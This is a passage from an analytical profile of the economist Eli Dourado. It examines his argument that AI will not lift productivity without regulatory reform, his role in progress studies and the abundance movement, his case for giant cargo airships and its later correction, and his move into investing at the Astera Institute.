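Two years later he took AI much more seriously. In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, from January 2023, he wrote that it seemed obvious that AI would soon create great abundance, then asked what would follow if it didn't. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Dourado thought this was still true after the Internet and the smartphone, and that AI might not show up in the statistics either.

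He tested the idea by taking large industries one at a time and asking what AI could do for each.

He thought land-use restrictions were the main cause of high housing costs in big cities. Residents and local politicians fight over these restrictions in person, and he did not see how software would change the outcome. He pointed out that the Internet had not even reduced estate agents' commissions, which were still nearly 6 percent of the price in most sales. Robots might help with construction, but he doubted that such expensive machines would be worth their cost.

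He was more hopeful about the technical side of energy. AI could help companies find underground resources, design turbines and discover battery materials. But anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a pipeline or a transmission line still faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits.

His examples from transport were mostly problems of rules and politics, which better design software would not fix. The Biden administration had opposed cutting the crew of cargo trains by even one person, supersonic flight over land was illegal, and subway lines cost far more in English-speaking countries than elsewhere.

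He saw the largest possible gain in health care, because a pill that replaces an operation saves a lot of skilled work. AI could help discover such drugs, but companies would still have to test them on people. He cited figures from the news site STAT showing that the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and he blamed most of the rise on dysfunction in the industry.

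He concluded that the stagnation would continue however good the models became, unless people also did the political work of removing these obstacles.

The exception was media, where no one needs a permit and the First Amendment protects newcomers. Dourado expected a flood of AI-made writing and video, but he put the whole industry at only about 2 percent of world output. A sector's effect on total productivity growth is roughly its share of output times its own productivity growth. If media productivity doubled in ten years, it would grow by about 7.2 percent a year:

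0.02 × 7.2 percent ≈ 0.14 percentage points a year

The United States would need about 1.8 more percentage points to get from the 0.17 percent a year he gave for the period since 2005 to his target of 2 percent. Health care is about 18 percent of the American economy, so the same doubling there would add about 1.3 points.

He also doubted that people would gain much from more content. As a child in Portugal in the 1980s, he had two television channels. By 2023 he had perhaps a million times as much to choose from, and he thought another millionfold increase might not change his life at all. His claim that language models can write but cannot judge their own output has held up poorly, since newer models are much better at checking and revising their work.

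### How well does the argument hold up?

AI can do the same tasks in every industry, which is the weakness of analyzing industries one by one. Hospitals, builders and power companies all employ people to write, schedule, program and keep accounts, and none of that work requires a permit. Suppose that over ten years AI takes over a fifth of all work at little cost. Workers receive about two thirds of national income, so firms could make the same output for about 13 percent less. That would add about 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth, more than nine times what the doubling in media would add.

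Dourado gave a partial answer in his essay. Computers also spread to every office, and he could not imagine doing research without Google, yet productivity growth stayed low. He felt that the statistics should be "through the roof", but he trusted them over his intuition.

But this depends on how he explains the years from 1995 to 2005, when US productivity did grow quickly. He wrote that the cause was "arguably" the opening of China's economy. Many economists who have studied the period credit computers, first because manufacturers got much better at making them and then because retailers and other firms learned to use them. If those economists are right, a digital technology has already raised growth across the economy for a decade without any reform of land use or clinical trials. AI chip makers could also raise productivity growth as computer makers did, if they keep improving quickly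 while their share of output grows.

Political obstacles can also weaken when people badly want what they block. Covid vaccines reached the public in less than a year because governments and companies treated them as urgent, and a series of promising AI-designed drugs might create similar pressure to speed up trials. Geothermal permitting may already be an example. Gallucci linked the House vote to rising demand for round-the-clock electricity, and noted that the bills would probably help companies that build data centers. AI's demand for power may therefore have helped the people who wrote the new rules. Dourado could fairly reply that their work was the kind of political work he had called for.

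Output per hour, the figure that news reports usually mean by "productivity", cannot settle the question. It can rise because workers have more equipment:

growth in output per hour = TFP growth + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour)

If a boom in data centers makes capital per hour grow by 3 percent a year, and a third of income goes to capital, output per hour rises by 1 percent a year even with no growth in TFP. Several years of TFP growth near 2 percent would count against Dourado's argument if building, permitting and drug trials remained as slow as before.

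He acknowledged that he could be wrong, recalling that as a teenager he watched a surfing clip over a dial-up modem at about one frame per second and decided that online video would never work. He added that if he had predicted only that online video would not contribute much to economic growth, he would have been right.

### At the Abundance Institute

As the institute's chief economist, Dourado kept to similar themes. On the podcast *The Permanent Problem*, he and the host, Brink Lindsey, discussed how most productivity growth happens outside research laboratories, which makes institutions and culture important. On the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*, he talked about reforms in health, housing, energy and transport, the same four sectors as in the AI essay. He and Koopman also wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in favour of small nuclear reactors.

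The institute had a separate head of AI policy, Neil Chilson, so its positions on AI regulation were not necessarily Dourado's. On its website, the institute was optimistic about AI and regretted that "better conversations" about it had not begun ten years earlier.

In his 2023 essay, Dourado discussed what AI might do for growth, but not whether AI is dangerous or how governments should regulate it. The harms he mentioned were wasted time, distraction and a flood of false content. To illustrate the last, he cited a Neal Stephenson novel in which the rich pay human editors to filter their news, most others rely on software, and some customers choose fake news because they prefer it.

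## What is his place in progress studies, and why did he turn to investing?

While Dourado was changing jobs, other people began to organise around the question he worked on. In July 2019 Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison published an essay in *The Atlantic* calling for a "new science of progress". They argued that some places and periods had advanced much faster than others, but scholars who studied why worked in separate fields and seldom turned their findings into advice. They proposed a single field, which they named progress studies, to study the causes of progress and advise on how to achieve it.

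The name caught on mostly outside universities. Jason Crawford, a former technology entrepreneur, built his blog into the Roots of Progress Institute, which trains writers and hosts an annual conference. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, works on policy in Washington. Collison's company, Stripe, publishes the magazine *Works in Progress*.

The abundance movement includes many of the same people but is more political. In *Abundance and collapse, with Eli Dourado*, Lindsey (2024) listed "supply-side progressives", "conservative futurists" and "state capacity libertarians" among its members. Supply-side progressives want the government to get more homes and power plants built, as well as help people pay for them. State capacity libertarians want free markets and a competent government. These groups disagree about much else, but all think that bad rules limit supply. Lindsey called Dourado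 a leading advocate of abundance.

Dourado has influenced both movements mainly through his writing. On the Progress Forum, a discussion site, he said he was glad that progress studies was still "decentralized and organic". In a question session there, held while he worked for the Utah think tank, he explained that he judged policy ideas by a test from Tom Kalil, a former White House science adviser. An idea is ready only if, given 15 minutes with a president who is then willing to phone someone, you could say whom to call and what to tell them. The geothermal exemption passes this test. Dourado thought that getting even a few such provisions into law would make a successful career.

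Another forum member worried that people who campaign for progress would skew their research on what causes it. Dourado replied that the danger comes from people whose real commitment is to something else, such as libertarianism or leftism, and who use the language of progress to promote it. He agreed that a few pure academics should keep a check on the advocates. He did not address the risk that sincere advocates will also grow attached to a favourite explanation.

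### Ideas, rules or culture

Dourado's favourite explanation for the Great Stagnation is regulation. He gave a talk on the stagnation's causes at the Progress Conference in October 2024. By his own account, some of his charts were so grim that he called that part "Dark Steven Pinker", after the psychologist known for charts of human improvement. But Smith (2024), in *How long can we sustain economic growth?*, wrote that nearly everyone there was a techno-optimist. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, Cowen had said, very tentatively, that the stagnation might be starting to end.

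The Stanford economist Charles Jones explained growth differently at the same conference. In his slides, Jones (2024), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, noted that a thousand workers need a thousand computers but can all use the same idea. Income per person therefore depends on the stock of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for new ones. In earlier work, Jones and three coauthors had put the relationship this way:

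growth from new ideas = number of researchers × ideas produced per researcher

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity had been falling for decades in one field after another. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace, for example, took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. On this view, growth slows unless the number of researchers rises fast enough to make up for the fall in productivity.

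Dourado thinks the problem is putting ideas to use, as he had argued in his essay on the 2020s. On the Progress Forum he asked whether ideas were getting harder to *use*. His example was Venezuela, where productivity collapsed although nobody had forgotten any ideas. He thinks a milder version happened in the United States after 1970, and he blames laws such as NEPA and the creation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

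Venezuela does show that bad institutions can lower TFP, but not that they caused the American slowdown. Productivity growth also fell in western Europe and Japan in the 1970s, though neither had NEPA or the American nuclear regulator. Jones's explanation fits this better, since rich countries draw on the same pool of ideas, but research has been getting harder gradually and the slowdown was abrupt. Both causes could have contributed. Crawford, in Roots of Progress' *Clarifications on tech stagnation*, blames bureaucratic research funding, too much regulation and a culture that turned against progress.

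Dourado also sees value in research. In the question session, he said he would choose a set of breakthroughs that included nanotechnology, benevolent AI and cures for cancer and ageing rather than a full programme of policy reform. But he thought the choice was close, and that the reforms were worth ten or more years of research breakthroughs.

### The case for giant airships

In early 2023 Dourado published *Cargo airships could be big*, an essay about an old technology that people had given up. He argued that aeroplanes had beaten passenger airships on speed, but that speed matters less for freight.

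Airships appealed to him because they improve with size. An airship's lift depends on the volume of its gas, which grows with the cube of its length, while its drag depends on area, which grows with the square. Doubling the length while keeping the same shape increases lift eightfold (2³) and drag fourfold (2²), so lift per unit of drag doubles.

Dourado and two friends, Ian McKay and Matt Sattler, hired an aeronautical engineer to work out the dimensions of an airship that could carry 500 metric tons for 12,000 km at 90 km/h. It would be 388 metres long, against 245 for the *Hindenburg*, and hold more than five times as much gas. The engineer also found that an airship with a tenth of the payload would still need to be 56 percent as long, and its transport efficiency would be 65 percent lower. Existing start-ups were mostly designing for 20 to 60 tons, which Dourado thought was far too small.

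He then compared what customers paid to move one ton of freight one kilometre in 2019:

| | Within the United States | International |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 83¢ | 40¢ |
| Truck | 11¢ | not available across oceans |
| Water | 2¢ | about 1¢ |

Inside the country, most freight goes by truck, which is neither the fastest nor the cheapest choice. Across an ocean, customers can choose only between a fast, expensive plane and a slow, cheap ship. Dourado thought airships could fill the gap. Container ships carry about 13 trillion ton-kilometres a year, and he supposed that airships would win half of that at 10 cents:

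6.5 trillion ton-km × $0.10 = $650 billion a year

The air freight industry earned $106 billion in 2019. Carrying that much freight would take about 25,000 airships, roughly the number of airliners in the world.

The $650 billion figure rests on a generous guess about how many customers would switch to airships. The same goods now cost about $65 billion to ship, at 1 cent per ton-kilometre, so their owners would have to pay ten times as much to save a few weeks. Some would, but half is a large share to assume. The comparison with trucks is also too favorable to airships, because trucks win much of their domestic business by going to places that boats cannot reach.

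Dourado had doubts of his own. He expected each airship to bring in $26 million a year and use $4 million worth of fuel, leaving $22 million to cover everything else, including construction, which he hoped could fall to around $100 million per ship. He also calculated that a year's helium production would fill only about 141 ships, so a large fleet would need hydrogen, which FAA guidance does not allow. Because small airships perform so badly, a start-up could not learn much from a cheap prototype. He was not sure anyone would fund such a company.

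### Coutre's correction

The essay spread well beyond progress studies. Dourado says that Veritasium's video *Should Airships Make a Comeback?*, which had 3.5 million views by October 2024, drew on it. Jim Coutre also read the essay. He had worked on rockets at SpaceX and then become chief engineer at Hyperloop, a high-speed transport start-up. In March 2023 he began a spreadsheet of the expected cost and required performance of every part of an uncrewed cargo airship.

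He found one big mistake, which Dourado admitted in *Cargo airships are happening* in October 2024. Dourado had assumed that air freight arrives within about a day. The flight takes less than a day, but the goods also pass through trucking companies, warehouses, customs brokers and airports at both ends, so delivery takes a week or more. An airship needs four or five days to cross the Pacific. If it collects goods at the sender's door and drops them at the customer's, it is faster than air freight.

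This means an airship operator could charge air freight prices instead of truck prices. At 40 cents per ton-kilometre, the ship in Dourado's essay would earn $104 million a year instead of $26 million, using the same amount of fuel. Dourado now thought airships were "definitely startupable".

The correction makes each airship more profitable but the market much smaller. Planes carried 264 billion ton-kilometres in 2019, and about 1,000 of these airships could carry all of it. Dourado still predicted "thousands" of them. To fill that many, operators would have to attract goods that now go by sea, and they could hardly do that at 40 cents. The new case also depends on door-to-door delivery. If an airship has to land at a freight terminal and hand its cargo to the same truckers and warehouses that planes use, it loses most of its advantage over them.

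Dourado got to know Coutre through Casey Handmer, an engineer who had worked for Coutre and doubted that airships had any economic value. In June 2024 Coutre spoke at the Hard Tech Weekend, which Dourado organised with Ben Reinhardt, the head of a nonprofit research lab, at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in California. That summer Coutre founded Airship Industries and raised its first round of funding. By Dourado's account, the largest investor in the round was his syndicate, a group of investors who put money into companies he selects.

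He had therefore become an investor while still chief economist at the Abundance Institute. He disclosed his stake in the same post where he admitted the error, and suggested that readers might join the syndicate. The post is useful for its reasoning, but by then he stood to gain if others agreed with him.

### Wind, ground handling and unloading

Airships are slow, so headwinds delay them badly. A ship cruising at 90 km/h into a 45 km/h headwind covers ground at half speed. Flying faster is expensive, because the power an airship needs rises with the cube of its speed and the fuel for a trip rises with the square. Dourado's answer was to use weather data to steer towards helpful winds, and the company also plans to rely on computer forecasts for its routes.

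Wind is more dangerous to airships near the ground, and many early ones were wrecked after it tore them from their moorings. *Rediscovering the arcane science of ground handling large airships*, a doctoral thesis (Camplin, 2007), is about reducing such risks for a new generation of very large airships. Hangars offer shelter but are expensive. The German company CargoLifter, which wanted to move loads of up to 160 tons, built a giant hangar near Berlin and later went out of business, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Dourado wanted airships sturdy enough to stay outdoors.

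Unloading is the hardest problem for this business. An airship floats because its lift matches its weight, so if it unloads 500 tons of cargo, it shoots upward. The simple remedy is to pump in 500 tons of water first. The ship could also reduce its lift by compressing some of its gas into tanks, but to offset 500 tons it would have to compress about half the gas on board, and Dourado doubted that any pump was fast and light enough.

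Airship Industries wants its ships to load and unload while hovering, so they don't have to moor at every stop. Lobner (2025), in *Airship Industries (USA)*, described rows of small electric thrusters along and around the hull that would hold the ship in place without the ground cables CargoLifter had planned to use. He noted that the company had not yet explained how it would exchange loads. Thrusters can steady a ship against gusts, but they are a poor substitute for ballast. Holding down a ship that had just lost 500 tons would take more than four times the takeoff thrust of a Boeing 747. Ground crews would have to swap containers for water or outgoing cargo a little at a time, and customers would need equipment for that at their sites.

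In May 2025, Lobner could describe the company's management team and revised design, but no aircraft. The company was advertising cost savings of up to 50 percent. If it plans to charge half the price of air freight, a ship of the size in Dourado's essay would earn about $52 million a year, still twice Dourado's first estimate.

LTA Research, a rival to Airship Industries, is further along and has flown the 124-metre Pathfinder 1, the first rigid airship in 85 years, over San Francisco. Aerospace America reported that the helium cells surged more in test flights than LTA's engineers had expected, so the engineers strengthened the bulkheads between the cells. Airship Industries will have to find and fix faults like this in a much larger ship if it follows Dourado's advice on size.

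### Astera

Dourado has called his career haphazard. On the forum he advised people to look for the most interesting thing going on and put themselves at the centre of it, so he probably did not plan his move into investing far in advance. But the move fits his view that ideas do little for growth until someone puts them to use. In *How we get to an abundant future*, Dourado (2025) announced in June that he had joined the Astera Institute and said he wanted to put his thinking about stalled progress "into practice".

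Deep Tech Week's *Astera Institute* describes Astera as a nonprofit in Emeryville, California, founded in 2020. Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, co-founded it. Astera does its own research on the brain and AI and supports outside scientists. It refuses to pay for publication in journals because it thinks they reward polished stories over useful findings.

Astera had hired Kyle McEneaney the previous autumn to start its investment programme, so Dourado did not create it. McEneaney (2024), in *Welcome Kyle McEneaney, our first Head of Strategic Investments*, argued that venture capital works well for software, which grows fast and needs little equipment, but badly for technologies that need years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars in facilities and equipment before anyone knows whether they work. A foundation can wait longer and accept a lower return. He wanted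 to back projects that mattered at large scale, that other funders neglected, and that would make it easier for others to act.

Astera treats grants and investments as a continuum. A foundation never gets a grant back, but an investment sometimes returns money the foundation can spend again. If Astera recovered 50 cents of each dollar on average and kept reinvesting it, every dollar would eventually pay for two dollars of projects (1 + 0.50 + 0.25 and so on). But investments suit only work that can earn revenue, so Astera still makes grants.

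Dourado proposed three tests for choosing projects, the same three he had offered the progress movement at the end of his 2024 talk:

- **Technoeconomics:** can the technology work, what will it cost, and how badly do customers want it?
- **Sociopolitics:** will regulators, institutions or the public block it?
- **Entrepreneurship:** can the team get more done than its resources would suggest?

Airships show how the tests work. Dourado credited Coutre with doing "all the technoeconomics" his own essay lacked, which is how Coutre found the mistake about delivery times. FAA certification and the rule against hydrogen are sociopolitical obstacles for airships. For entrepreneurship, Dourado again borrowed from Kalil, who defines an entrepreneur as someone not limited by the resources they control. The tests do not produce a score, and two careful people could apply them to the same company and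 disagree.

Astera made its best-known investment before Dourado joined. It led a $200 million round for the AI company Imbue in September 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Astera Institute on Investment in Imbue* (2023).

Since he joined, it has led a funding round of more than $100 million for Last Energy, a Texas company that wants to build 20-megawatt nuclear reactors in factories. Bloomberg Government's *Last Energy Raises $100 Million to Build Small Reactor* (2025) dates the announcement to December 2025. Last Energy planned to use the money to finish a smaller pilot reactor, which it hoped would reach a sustained chain reaction in 2026.

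The investment fits what Dourado had said on the forum about small reactors. He thought their power would always cost more than power from a large plant, at best 4 cents per kilowatt-hour compared with 2. But he also thought factories could make identical small reactors, while builders design each large plant from scratch. His role in the decision is unclear, since Last Energy's *Financing Round Secures Capital For Pilot Reactor* quotes McCaleb and not him.

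It is also unclear how much difference Astera's money made. Last Energy said investors had offered more than it planned to raise, so it could perhaps have raised the $100 million without a charity. McEneaney had wanted to fund what others neglected, but by late 2025 AI's demand for electricity had made nuclear start-ups popular with investors. Astera may still have mattered if other investors joined because it led the round.
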